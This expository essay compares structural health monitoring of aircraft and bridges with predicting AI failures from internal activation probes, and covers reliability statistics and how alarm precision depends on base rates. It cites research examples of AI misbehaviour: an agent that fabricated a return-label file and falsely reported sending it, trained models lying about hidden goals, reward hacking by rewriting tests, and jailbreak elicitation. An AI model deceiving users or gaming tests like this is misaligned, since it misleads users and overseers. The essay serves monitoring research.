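# Predicting AI failure from internal signals instead of track record: a comparison with structural health monitoring

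## Track records and internal signals

Predicting failure from internal signals means measuring what happens inside a system while it works and using those measurements to judge whether it is likely to fail. The older method uses the system's track record, which is everything it has done so far, including its service history, test results and past accidents. Engineers who maintain bridges, aircraft and machinery have used both methods for decades, and they call the internal one structural health monitoring. AI developers can now make a similar choice between judging a model by how it has behaved and examining the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its answer. Researchers have found traces of lying in those numbers that may not be apparent from the answer itself.

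### Retiring a part by hours or by strain

The F/A-18 Hornet, a fighter that American, Canadian and Australian forces have flown since the 1980s, illustrates the difference. Its wings join the fuselage at the centre barrel, a section built around three aluminium bulkheads, and a break in any one of them can destroy the aircraft. To go by track record, a fleet manager simply counts flight hours and stops flying the early models at 6,000, the manufacturer's design life. When the US Navy wanted longer service, it put a test airframe through two simulated lifetimes of loading, noted where it was damaged, and inspected those places across the fleet. *High Flight Hour Program Extends Legacy Hornet Life*, from the Navy's aircraft command, NAVAIR, describes how this work raised the limit to 8,000 hours and then towards 10,000.

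One hour of flying can do far more harm to an aircraft than another. The Government of Canada's *CF-18 Hornet Estimated Life Expectancy* names low-level training, which Canadian pilots all but stopped after 1997, as a major cause of fatigue because it involves hard manoeuvring with a load of weapons. It compares the aircraft to a car bought to last ten years, which might last seven or twenty depending on how it is driven. Regulations cap airliners' flight hours and flight cycles, but *On the Potential of Extending Aircraft Service Time* (2020) points out that airframes reach the cap after unequal amounts of stress, and proposes retiring each one based on a fatigue damage index instead.

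The Hornet already has such an index. It measures the share of the certified safe life that an individual airframe has used, so 1.0 means all of it. According to NAVAIR's *FRCSW Center Barrel Program*, the Navy replaces the centre barrel in aircraft whose index exceeds 0.62, and scraps an aircraft at 1.0 or at 10,000 flight hours, whichever comes first.

White, Molent and colleagues, in *A History of Tracking Fatigue of the RAAF F/A-18 Hornet*, explain how the Australian air force gets from a strain gauge to a number of this kind. The gauge sits at the wing root and records the peaks and troughs of strain in each flight. Software pairs these into loading cycles of different sizes. Tests on small metal specimens show how many cycles of a given size, N, the metal survives, so n cycles of that size use up n/N of its life. Adding up over all sizes gives

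D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

and the simple rule expects failure when D reaches 1. In practice engineers tie the index to a full-scale test. Phillips and Mills (2025), in *An overview of the improvements made to the F/A-18F and EA-18G*, describe gauges in the same positions on the later Super Hornets and on the airframe that the manufacturer tested, with a safety factor typically equal to 2. The method has a weak spot, which is that small errors in strain become large errors in damage: a gauge that reads 10% wrong can shift the calculated damage by as much as 50%.

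Knowing the loads is still valuable. White and colleagues report that the British military standard Australia adopted for the Hornet requires an extra safety factor of 1.5 for unmonitored structure. That would cut a 6,000-hour life to 4,000 hours.

A Canadian centre barrel reached its safe-life limit at about 3,500 hours, compared with the nominal 6,000, according to Molent, Dixon and Barter (2004) in *Flaw Identification Through The Application Of Loading (FINAL)*. They do not say how Canada arrived at that limit, and some of the gap may come from a different test standard rather than from rough flying. After the barrel was retired, they loaded it in a rig until its bulkheads broke, which revealed nine cracking sites that inspectors could not have detected when it left service.

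By the time White and colleagues wrote, the Australian fleet had flown more than 300,000 hours and lost four aircraft, none of them to structural causes. A manager could not tell from that record which airframe was closest to structural failure. Accident counts are lagging indicators, which change only after something has gone wrong. A leading indicator changes early enough before a failure for someone to act, and the fatigue index is meant to be one. Flight hours fall somewhere in between, because they rise before a failure but rise just as fast in gentle flying as in violent flying. An internal signal can also come too late to be a leading indicator, as with a gauge that jumps at the instant a bulkhead snaps.

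### Structural health monitoring

The Hornet's gauge measures load, and software infers the damage from the load. Sensors that detect damage directly have been less successful on aircraft. Lindgren's *History and Challenges for Structural Health Monitoring* reviews work on permanently attached damage sensors since the late 1970s and finds none on the US Air Force's fixed-wing aircraft outside experiments.

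The field is chiefly about such sensors. *The Past, Present and Future of Structural Health Monitoring* (Farrar, Dervilis and Worden, 2025) defines structural health monitoring as putting a damage-detection strategy into practice for aerospace, civil and mechanical structures. The sensors usually stay in place while the structure keeps working, whereas in conventional testing a technician takes the structure out of service and examines a spot chosen beforehand. A structure's response to a load depends on its mass, its stiffness and how it dissipates energy. A fatigue crack makes a beam locally more flexible, which lowers the frequency at which the beam naturally vibrates. An engineer can detect the drop by comparing new measurements with a baseline taken when the beam was undamaged.

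Farrar (2014), in *Structural Health Monitoring Using Statistical Pattern Recognition*, a course for engineers, divides the process into four steps. To detect a worn bearing in a motor, for example, engineers first decide what to monitor by asking which damage matters, whether catching it is worth the cost, and under what conditions the motor runs. Second, they acquire data by recording the motor's vibration with an accelerometer. Third, they extract features from the recording, which are a few numbers that change with damage, such as the strength of the vibration at certain frequencies. Fourth, they use a statistical model to determine whether those features are far enough from the baseline to classify the bearing as damaged. The last two steps are necessary because sensors cannot measure damage directly, which is one of the field's axioms.

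Damage and failure are different things. Farrar defines damage as a change in a system's material, geometry or connections that harms its present or future performance, which always implies a comparison between two states. Failure comes when the part, or the whole structure, stops doing its job. Between the two there may be years. Molent and colleagues found that cracks in the Hornet's bulkheads grow exponentially,

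a = a₀ · e^(βN)

where a₀ is the depth of the initial flaw, N is the amount of loading so far and β depends on the material, the shape and the load. Their illustration is a flaw of 0.01 mm that becomes critical at 10 mm. That is a thousandfold growth, so each third of the life multiplies the depth by ten: 0.1 mm after one third, 1 mm after two. The inspection instruments of the time needed a crack of at least 1 mm. An inspector would therefore have had only the final third in which to find it, although the damage was there from the start.

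Detecting damage is also easier than predicting how long the structure has left. Farrar lists five questions of rising difficulty: whether there is damage, where it is, what type it is, how severe it is, and how much useful life remains. Answering the last is called damage prognosis. The monitoring group at UC San Diego describes it as combining an assessment of the structure's present condition with probable future loads and models of how the structure fails. *A coupled approach to developing damage prognosis solutions* (2003) adds usage records, earlier component tests and the operator's feel for how the system is responding, so prognosis still uses the track record as one input among several.

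### Reading a language model from inside

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which recalculate each list using the tokens that came before. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. For one token at one layer, they form a list, h, which has thousands of entries in a large model. Users don't see the activations, but whoever runs the model can save them.

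A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. The most common sort, the linear probe, takes the list h from one layer and one token and calculates

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

which is the formula that *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives for the probability that a response is deceptive. Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1.

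Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and the probe had w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. For a response with h = (2, −1), the sum is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = 1.5, which the sigmoid converts to a score of about 0.82. For another response with h = (−0.5, 1), the sum is −1.25 and the score is about 0.22. If the alarm threshold is 0.5, only the first response triggers the alarm.

To set the weights, a researcher collects transcripts with known labels, runs them through the model without changing it, saves the activations, and lets an algorithm adjust w and b until deceptive examples score near 1 and honest ones near 0. A simpler method, the mass-mean probe, subtracts the average activations of the honest examples from those of the deceptive ones and uses the difference as w. The hard part is getting the labels right. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) assembled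 163,016 transcripts. In most of them, the model contradicts a fact stated earlier, so the text alone is enough to settle the label. The paper also matched the lengths of honest and deceptive examples, because if the lies were longer, a probe would learn to detect long transcripts.

It is safer to treat the probe's score as a ranking, with a threshold that someone has to choose, than as a probability. A score of 0.82 might mean something close to an 82% chance that the model is lying if real use resembled the training data, but exactly half of those 163,016 transcripts contain a falsehood, and the share in real use may be different. It also matters which model's activations the probe reads. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on nine models, many of them closed to outsiders, so it replayed the finished transcripts through a separate open model and probed that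 one. Its signal therefore comes from a model that read the transcript rather than from the agent that wrote it.

### What counts as failure in an AI model

Probe researchers have studied deception more closely than any other failure. In one task set by Zhang and colleagues, an agent had to return a cabinet bought online and forward the return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the label's filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent got the higher score for completing the task, so a track record based on these scores would favor the agent that misled its user. Zhang and colleagues call a report deceptive if it materially misleads the user, whatever the model "believed". Hollinsworth and colleagues use a narrower target, statements that the model itself takes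 to be false.

For falsehoods of this narrower kind, behaviour may hold no evidence at all. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. Both denied having the same hidden goal, but one was lying, while the other had a different goal and was telling the truth. With the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) removed, the transcripts had the same structure, much like two airframes with the same hours in the logbook. A probe on the activations flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The probe was a small neural network that looks across many tokens and layers, which makes it larger than a linear probe, and researchers had trained the hidden goals into the models. Still, this is a fairly clean case of an internal signal distinguishing lies from honest denials when the visible record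 could not.

A second kind of failure is cheating on a task, which researchers often call reward hacking. For example, a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Harmful compliance means giving help that the model should refuse, such as writing working malware for someone who plans an attack. A robot policy, the neural network that turns camera images into movements, fails when the robot does not do its job, for instance when it drops a cup it was supposed to put on a shelf. People can see this kind of failure without a probe, but internal signals might give early warning of it. Internal signals might also reveal deception that would otherwise be invisible.

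### How to measure an alarm

The same few measures apply to both bridges and language models. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 transcripts, 20 of them deceptive, and flags 15 of the deceptive ones and 49 of the honest ones.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How common the failure is among all cases | 20 of 1,000, or 2% |
| Recall | Share of harmful cases that set off the alarm | 15 of 20, or 75% |
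| False-positive rate | Share of harmless cases that set off the alarm | 49 of 980, or 5% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that turn out to be right | 15 of 64, or 23% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | At 0.95, the deceptive transcript scores higher in 95 of 100 random pairs |
| Lead time | Interval between the warning and the failure | Alarm at step 12, false report at step 15: three steps |

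Precision is low in this example even though the false-positive rate looks respectable, simply because honest transcripts are so much more numerous.

Papers on probes tend to report AUROC first, but it averages over every possible threshold, while an operator must use one. The probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues used on the two hidden-goal denials had an AUROC of 0.995, close to the maximum of 1. At the threshold they applied, it still missed 6% of the lies and raised a false alarm on 3% of the honest denials.

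Papers often don't report lead time, and a detector can do very well on the other measures with hardly any. Hollinsworth and colleagues use a probe to score an agent after each action it takes. In one run they plot, the agent has secret instructions to pursue a second task, and the probe's score crosses the alarm threshold at the step where the agent starts that task. That may leave time to stop the later steps, but the probe is detecting behavior already under way, which is closer to finding a crack than to forecasting one.

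## What theory says each kind of evidence can show

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a developer runs a model 3,000 times on tasks where it could do harm, and it never does. Its failure rate, p, might still be above zero, because a rare failure may simply not have come up. Each run comes out clean with probability 1 − p, so if the runs are independent, all n of them come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the same formula for control software that receives a steady stream of inputs. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record is the one that would have produced such a record only 5% of the time:

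(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n

This is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, takes it from Hanley's 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" For the developer above, 3,000 clean runs support a failure rate below 0.1%. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes 3 million clean runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a one-in-a-million rate may be too high, because at a million queries a day it means about one failure a day.

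The bound is a worst case, but it's easily mistaken for an estimate. Suppose an old model fails 1% of the time and its replacement has had 100 clean runs, which bounds the replacement's failure rate at 3%. Someone who compares 3% with 1% will keep the old model, although the new one may well be better. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious bounds can lead to poor decisions in this way. They prefer to start from what is already known about similar cases and update it with the clean runs.

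Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, take that approach to software. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program, they calculate the chance that it will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure:

P = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. Civil aircraft regulators ask for fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the observer would need to have already watched a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

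Prior knowledge could shorten the testing, but it would have to be very strong. In one example, the testers want to show a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. They would need to believe that the median was a million hours before they started testing.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in the same year. They calculated that running 10,000 copies of a system at once, each with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure per ten-hour flight, would still take 114 years, on average, to produce one failure. They also considered fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs early in debugging and on less than 0.1% after the sixth fix. If the trend held, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent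 failures tend to be found first, leaving those that rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

Testing is easier for AI developers in one respect. A flight computer has to handle perhaps ten inputs a second for hours on end, whereas an AI developer can run millions of separate prompts on copies of a language model. Butler and Finelli concede that testing can establish very high reliability when a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run through them quickly. But they add that someone must also decide whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it. For a chatbot, someone would have to judge 3 million transcripts to support one claim about one version of the model.

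### Updates and new uses

The rule of three also assumes that the next run resembles the earlier ones, and an update breaks that assumption. Littlewood and Strigini note that most software reliability models treat every fix as perfect, while a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. In their view, the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the repaired program for a long time and see no failure caused by the fix. Retraining a language model is a broader change than repairing a line of code, because it can alter weights throughout the network.

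A developer's success with earlier models is poor support for a claim about rare disasters in its next one. Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for this. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no view about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight good releases, that chance is 90%. Even this is probably too high, because it assumes that the ninth release is the same kind of thing as the other eight, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

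A track record is also weaker evidence for a new use, because reliability belongs to a program in a particular setting. The same operating system fails at very different rates at different sites. Aircraft engineers can compensate by loading a test wing harder than any pilot will and inferring that gentler loads are safe. This works because stress is a known quantity and its effects grow smoothly. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software normally has neither property, so no "harder" test covers all the easier ones. Angell and colleagues found much the same in language models, where innocent rewordings of a query changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, writes from OpenAI's experience that, despite extensive testing, some failures appear only under the full range of real use.

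Some regulators responded by limiting how much they relied on software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry in the early 1990s did not let anyone assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. Testing can demonstrate that level, since by the rule of three it takes 30,000 demands without a failure.

### Forecasting failures that testing has not produced

Counting failures wastes information, because it records each test run only as a yes or a no, while the model assigns a probability to every answer it might have given. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses those probabilities to predict failures that nobody has yet seen. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, might fail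 100 times in a row and still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. Researchers can estimate the elicitation probability by sampling many answers to the same query. They can also calculate the probability of one specific answer directly, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each successive token.

Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few worst queries, so Jones and colleagues study how the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of queries grows. They convert each probability p into a score,

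ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line at the top end. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. On a straight line, it falls by a third of its current value with every further factor of ten. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

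Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models by requesting instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They also got useful forecasts of how often a model would choose power-seeking options in multiple-choice questions, though a model's answers may not match what it does when it is free to act.

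The forecasts depend heavily on ten data points, and the longest extrapolation tested was about a thousandfold. They also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, so the method does little for new uses. It addresses the problem of scale well and the problem of updates partly, since a developer can repeat a small test on each new version.

Angell and colleagues use the model's activations to reduce the number of samples needed even further. They take the difference between the average activations of harmful and safe examples, much as a mass-mean probe does with deceptive and honest ones. Adding this difference to the model's activations as it runs, which researchers call steering, produces an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. They sample from this version and correct for the bias by counting a harmful answer as a thousandth of a failure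 if the unsafe version was 1,000 times more likely than the original to write it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. Without steering, 500 samples with no failures would only have put the rate below 0.6%.

Their results also show that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing the same request. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. It complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer to each. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

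*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes an OpenAI method that addresses the problem of updates more directly. It takes real conversations with the current model, deletes the last reply, and has the new model write that reply instead. Another model then grades the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among kinds whose frequency later changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from prompts chosen for their difficulty. Across all 20 kinds, though, it was no more accurate on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its largest error was for a form of reward hacking that was 21 times as common as predicted. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated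 and real environments, such as how the model's tools behaved, so better engineering might remove them.

Jones and colleagues use output probabilities, which users don't normally see, and Angell and colleagues use activations. The strongest defence of judging models by their behaviour therefore relies partly on internal signals.

### Testing the axioms on activations

In 2007, Worden, Farrar, Manson and Park published seven axioms about what internal signals can show in structural monitoring. They meant them as fundamental truths that nobody in the field had contradicted. UC San Diego's monitoring group reproduces the list. In *Discussion about the Axioms of Structural Health Monitoring*, Dixit thinks the intent is mostly right but the wording is often confusing. Dixit also finds that some axioms follow from others, and would replace the seven with three.

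| Axiom, paraphrased | Dixit's objection |
|---|---|
| I. All materials have flaws | True, but nothing useful follows from it |
| II. Assessing damage requires a comparison of two system states | One state is often enough |
| III. Finding damage and its location can be done without labelled examples; finding its type and severity generally needs them | An axiom can't contain the word "generally" |
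| IVa. Sensors cannot measure damage; signal processing and statistics must extract it | The first half is just the definition of a sensor, and the second is a special case of a reworded axiom II |
| IVb. Without intelligent feature extraction, a measurement that is more sensitive to damage is also more sensitive to changing conditions | Feature extraction comes after sensing, so it can't affect the sensitivity of a measurement |
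| V. The length and time scales of damage dictate the sensing system | Some methods work whatever the scale |
| VI. Sensitivity to damage trades against noise rejection | Contradicts itself |
| VII. The smallest detectable damage is inversely proportional to the frequency range of the vibration | The supporting example is about frequency, not range |

Axiom IVa matters most for probes. A developer has far better sensors than a bridge engineer, because software can save every activation exactly, but no activation is itself a measurement of deception. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of efforts to work out how neural networks compute, reports that a single artificial neuron tends to respond to several kinds of feature, so one that is active when the model lies may also be active for other reasons. A probe performs the feature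 extraction that the axiom calls for by computing the weighted sum w·h, and the classification by comparing that sum with the alarm threshold. Dixit is right that the axiom is close to a definition, but it is still a useful warning against treating a probe's score as a direct measurement of deception.

A baseline is harder to define for an AI model than for a bridge. For a bridge, the two states in axiom II are usually the same bridge before and after damage. If an AI model learned to deceive during training, there was never a finished, healthy version of it to measure, and the half-trained network can't serve as one because it is a different system. A crack also stays in the steel between measurements, while a model can lie in one reply and be honest in the next with the same weights. Probe researchers use a collection of honest replies as the baseline, and the subtraction in a mass-mean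 probe makes the comparison explicit.

Dixit denies that damage assessment needs a baseline. For example, a shopper can reject a bad tomato without having seen it when it was good, and a railway worker can tap a rail and hear that it is cracked. One technical method also locates damage in a beam from the curvature of the damaged beam alone. Worden and colleagues had argued that this method uses the textbook equation for an undamaged beam as an implicit baseline. Dixit considers the equation knowledge rather than a second state of the system.

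This disagreement has practical consequences for AI. If general knowledge can replace a baseline, a probe could judge a model that has never been healthy, much as the railway worker judges an unfamiliar rail. The worker can do this because rails of the same kind ring alike. But a probe is fitted to the model that supplied its training data, and another model may arrange the same information quite differently. The honest replies also have to come from the model under suspicion, and someone has to know that they are honest. Worden and colleagues seem closer to the truth, at least for probes, because some comparison is unavoidable and a poor choice of honest examples makes that comparison unreliable.

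Axiom VI says that an algorithm's sensitivity to damage trades off against its ability to reject noise. Dixit objects that an algorithm which detects damage better must already be rejecting noise better. In the original paper's demonstration, noise at a tenth of the signal hid any loss of stiffness smaller than 30%, while noise at a fiftieth allowed losses of 5% to be detected. Dixit takes this to show only that noise makes damage harder to detect. The axiom is true of one detector at different settings but false as a comparison between detectors. Suppose a probe's scores for honest replies are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for deceptive replies are distributed the same way but with mean 2. An alarm threshold of 1 catches 84% of the deceptive replies and flags 16% of the honest ones. Raising the threshold to 2 cuts the false alarms to 2% but catches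 only half of the deceptive replies. Every choice of threshold for this probe involves that trade-off. A better probe, with a deceptive mean of 4, would catch 98% at the same 2% false-alarm rate.

The other axioms transfer with varying success. Flaws seem to be universal in models, as in materials. For 18% of the requests, even the most reliable of the five models that Angell and colleagues sampled gave a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 tries. Axiom III also holds, because software can flag unusual activations without labels but needs labelled examples to distinguish deception from, say, a rare language. Changing conditions interfere with probes, as changes in temperature interfere with monitoring bridges. The scale of the failure matters too, since a false word may occupy one token while a misleading report builds up over hundreds. Only axiom VII has no counterpart, because it concerns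 the physics of waves. Detecting a small crack requires a high frequency, and nothing in a language model corresponds to the frequency at which an engineer shakes a beam.

### What physics supplies

The simplest vibrating structure is a mass m on a spring of stiffness k. When the mass is a distance x from its resting place, the spring pulls it back with a force kx, so its acceleration is −(k/m)x. If it swings f times a second, x follows a cosine, A · cos(2πft), whose acceleration is −(2πf)²x. Both expressions describe the same motion, so (2πf)² = k/m, and

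f = (1/2π)√(k/m)

If damage reduces the stiffness by 10% and leaves the mass unchanged, the frequency falls to √0.9, or about 0.949, times its old value, a drop of about 5%. A bridge deck that swayed 2 times a second would then sway about 1.9 times.

Before anything breaks, an engineer can use the formula to predict whether the frequency will rise or fall, and by roughly how much. The engineer can also use it to infer a stiffness loss of about 10% from a measured 5% drop in frequency. The formula applies to a bridge that has never been damaged, so nobody has to collect examples of that bridge failing.

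A real bridge behaves like many masses and springs, and a crack softens only one spot, so the overall frequency may barely change. Farrar and colleagues describe how engineers in the 1990s tried to get around this with detailed computer models. They adjusted the stiffness of each part until the model vibrated like the real structure, repeated this after suspected damage, and compared the two results. The adjustment is an ill-posed problem, which means the measurements may not determine a single answer, and the approach stalled when engineers tried it on structures in everyday service. Engineers then turned to statistical methods that learn from data, as probes do. They still use physics to choose which measurements to make and to catch some implausible results. For example, they would check the sensor if a crack appeared to make a beam vibrate faster, because a crack should reduce stiffness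 and slow the vibration.

In a sense, an exact law also governs language models. Given all the activations at one layer, the arithmetic of the remaining layers determines the probability of every possible next token. But nobody has a short formula for predicting an act such as deceiving a user from a few of those activations. Developers design the training process, but the network learns its own way of doing the task, and Sharkey and colleagues write that developers almost never understand it. Whether an act is deceptive can also depend on facts outside the network, such as whether the file an agent says it sent was the right one.

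A probe therefore rests on correlation, which Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's open problems. Training finds whatever weights best separate the labelled examples, even if those weights track the length of a transcript rather than deception. An engineer who got the direction of a bridge's frequency shift wrong would notice, because the formula gives the sign in advance. But no theory gives the sign or size of any weight in w, so the only way to catch a wrong weight is to test the probe on new examples.

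Researchers can go beyond correlation by changing a model's activations and observing the effect. Angell and colleagues steered a model this way, and harmful answers became common. Their result shows that pushing the activations in a certain direction can cause harmful answers. It doesn't show that harmful answers in normal use arise the same way, or that the activations' position along that direction predicts them, which a monitor would need.

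### When an internal signal can give warning

An internal signal can be a leading indicator only if the failure has a precursor that appears early enough for someone to act and that the sensor can detect. The cracks in the Hornet's bulkheads existed from the start, but inspectors could find them only in the last third of a bulkhead's life, so the sensitivity of the instruments determined the lead time.

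Some language model failures may have no precursor. When a model repeats a falsehood it learned as fact, there is no reason to expect any trace of lying. Random sampling also limits prediction. Suppose a request draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Before the first token of the answer, the activations are the same in every try because the model has processed the same text. The tries diverge only when the system picks different tokens at random. Before then, an operator with a perfect probe could learn that the risk is 1 in 10,000, but not which try will go wrong. Any sign that distinguishes the harmful answer can appear only after the answer has begun, perhaps only a few words before the harm.

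How much warning is needed depends on who or what responds. Software can halt a model between one token and the next, but a person who reviews alarms needs minutes, and an agent may have sent an email by then. We need experiments to find out how much warning activations give. Complete access to the activations doesn't guarantee that we can read the signal. A linear probe can detect a property only if some weighted sum of the activations tracks it, so it will miss a property that the network stores only nonlinearly.

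A further condition is that the system does not adapt to the measurement. Structures meet this condition automatically, since a girder cracks the same way with or without an accelerometer bolted to it. AI models can fail it, and Williams and colleagues give this as one reason ordinary tests before release can mislead.

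## How many false alarms a monitor can afford

Even a timely warning can be wrong, and when failures are rare, most warnings are false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts, only 23% of the alarms were correct. The failures that worry AI developers most are probably much rarer than the 2% assumed there, so the share of correct alarms would be far lower.

### Bayes' rule for alarms

Suppose a monitor checks N cases and the base rate is π. Then πN cases are harmful, and a monitor with recall R flags RπN of them. The other (1 − π)N cases are harmless, and with a false-positive rate of F the monitor flags F(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms cancels N and leaves

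precision = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π))

This is Bayes' rule applied to alarms. It is often easier to use in the form of odds, meaning true alarms divided by false ones:

odds after an alarm = π/(1 − π) × R/F

An alarm therefore multiplies the odds that a case is harmful by R/F, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio.

Suppose an AI company handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. A probe with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 of the 100 harmful sessions and about 100,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. A flagged session has 90 times the usual odds of being harmful, but harmful sessions are so rare that only about one alarm in 1,100 is correct.

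Better recall would hardly help, since even perfect recall would add only ten true alarms. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that watches computer networks for intruders, concluding that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor and has to be about 1 in 100,000, which may be unattainable. Similarly, for half of the AI company's alarms to be right, the probe's false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 1 in 110,000.

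In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, about 24 of every 25 citations that GPT-5.1 flagged were false alarms at a base rate of 2%. That implies a likelihood ratio of only about 2, so a flag doubled the odds that the citation was faulty. Precision changes with the base rate, but the likelihood ratio need not, so a benchmark can still show which of two checkers would be more precise in use. The precision figures don't carry over to real traffic, which contains far less misuse than benchmarks do (*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, 2026).

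### A second check

The usual remedy is to check flagged cases again. Suppose the company uses a language model to review every session the probe flags, and the model also has 90% recall but a false-positive rate of only 0.1%. It confirms 81 of the 90 true alarms and about 100 of the 100,000 false ones, so precision rises to 45%. It also misses nine more sessions, bringing the total missed to 19. Together the two checks have a false-positive rate of 1% × 0.1%, or 1 in 100,000, which is the level Axelsson asked for.

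Multiplying the rates is valid only if the two checks err independently. That is, the reader must be no more likely to flag a harmless session that the probe flagged than any other harmless session, and the same must hold for misses. But both might well flag a novelist who asks how a poison works. The table shows what happens if the reader repeats the probe's verdict in some share of the flagged sessions and judges the rest independently.

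| Share of verdicts repeated | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 1% | 81 | 1,100 | 7% |
| 10% | 82 | 10,100 | 0.8% |
| All | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |

An overlap of 1% makes false alarms eleven times as common. If the overlap is complete, the second check adds nothing. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI tools that probe computer systems for weaknesses, models the problem similarly. In its example, a second check raises precision from 14% to 57% if the errors are independent. According to the study, two models of the same family tend to fail on the same inputs even when they are prompted differently.

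Experimental results differ on how much a second check adds. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that combining a probe with a language model improved results even when the language model alone did worse than the probe, which suggests that they make different errors. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, found no gain. In Raghav's simulations, one AI agent held a secret, such as an access token, and another agent pressed for it over up to 20 rounds. A probe read the first agent's activations before each output. Raghav allowed the monitor to halt at most one in twenty of the episodes in which the agent never gave up the secret. Under that limit, the probe alone caught 10 of 38 leaks, and the best pairing of the probe with a text check caught 9.

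The way each design combines its two detectors may explain part of this. Raghav's pairing halted the agent only if both detectors flagged the same output, and at such strict settings the text check missed most leaks. The high-stakes system instead sends the language model the cases where the probe is least certain. Raghav suggests passing alarms to a reviewer who has different information, such as a person or a check that can read the drafted reply. That seems right, since a reviewer with the same evidence is most likely to repeat the original mistakes.

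Staged checks also take little compute. A probe reuses numbers that the monitored model has already computed, and the language model that does the second check, which needs more compute, runs on only a small share of sessions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues in which such a system performed nearly as well as the language model alone, using little more compute than the probe alone.

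### Repeated testing

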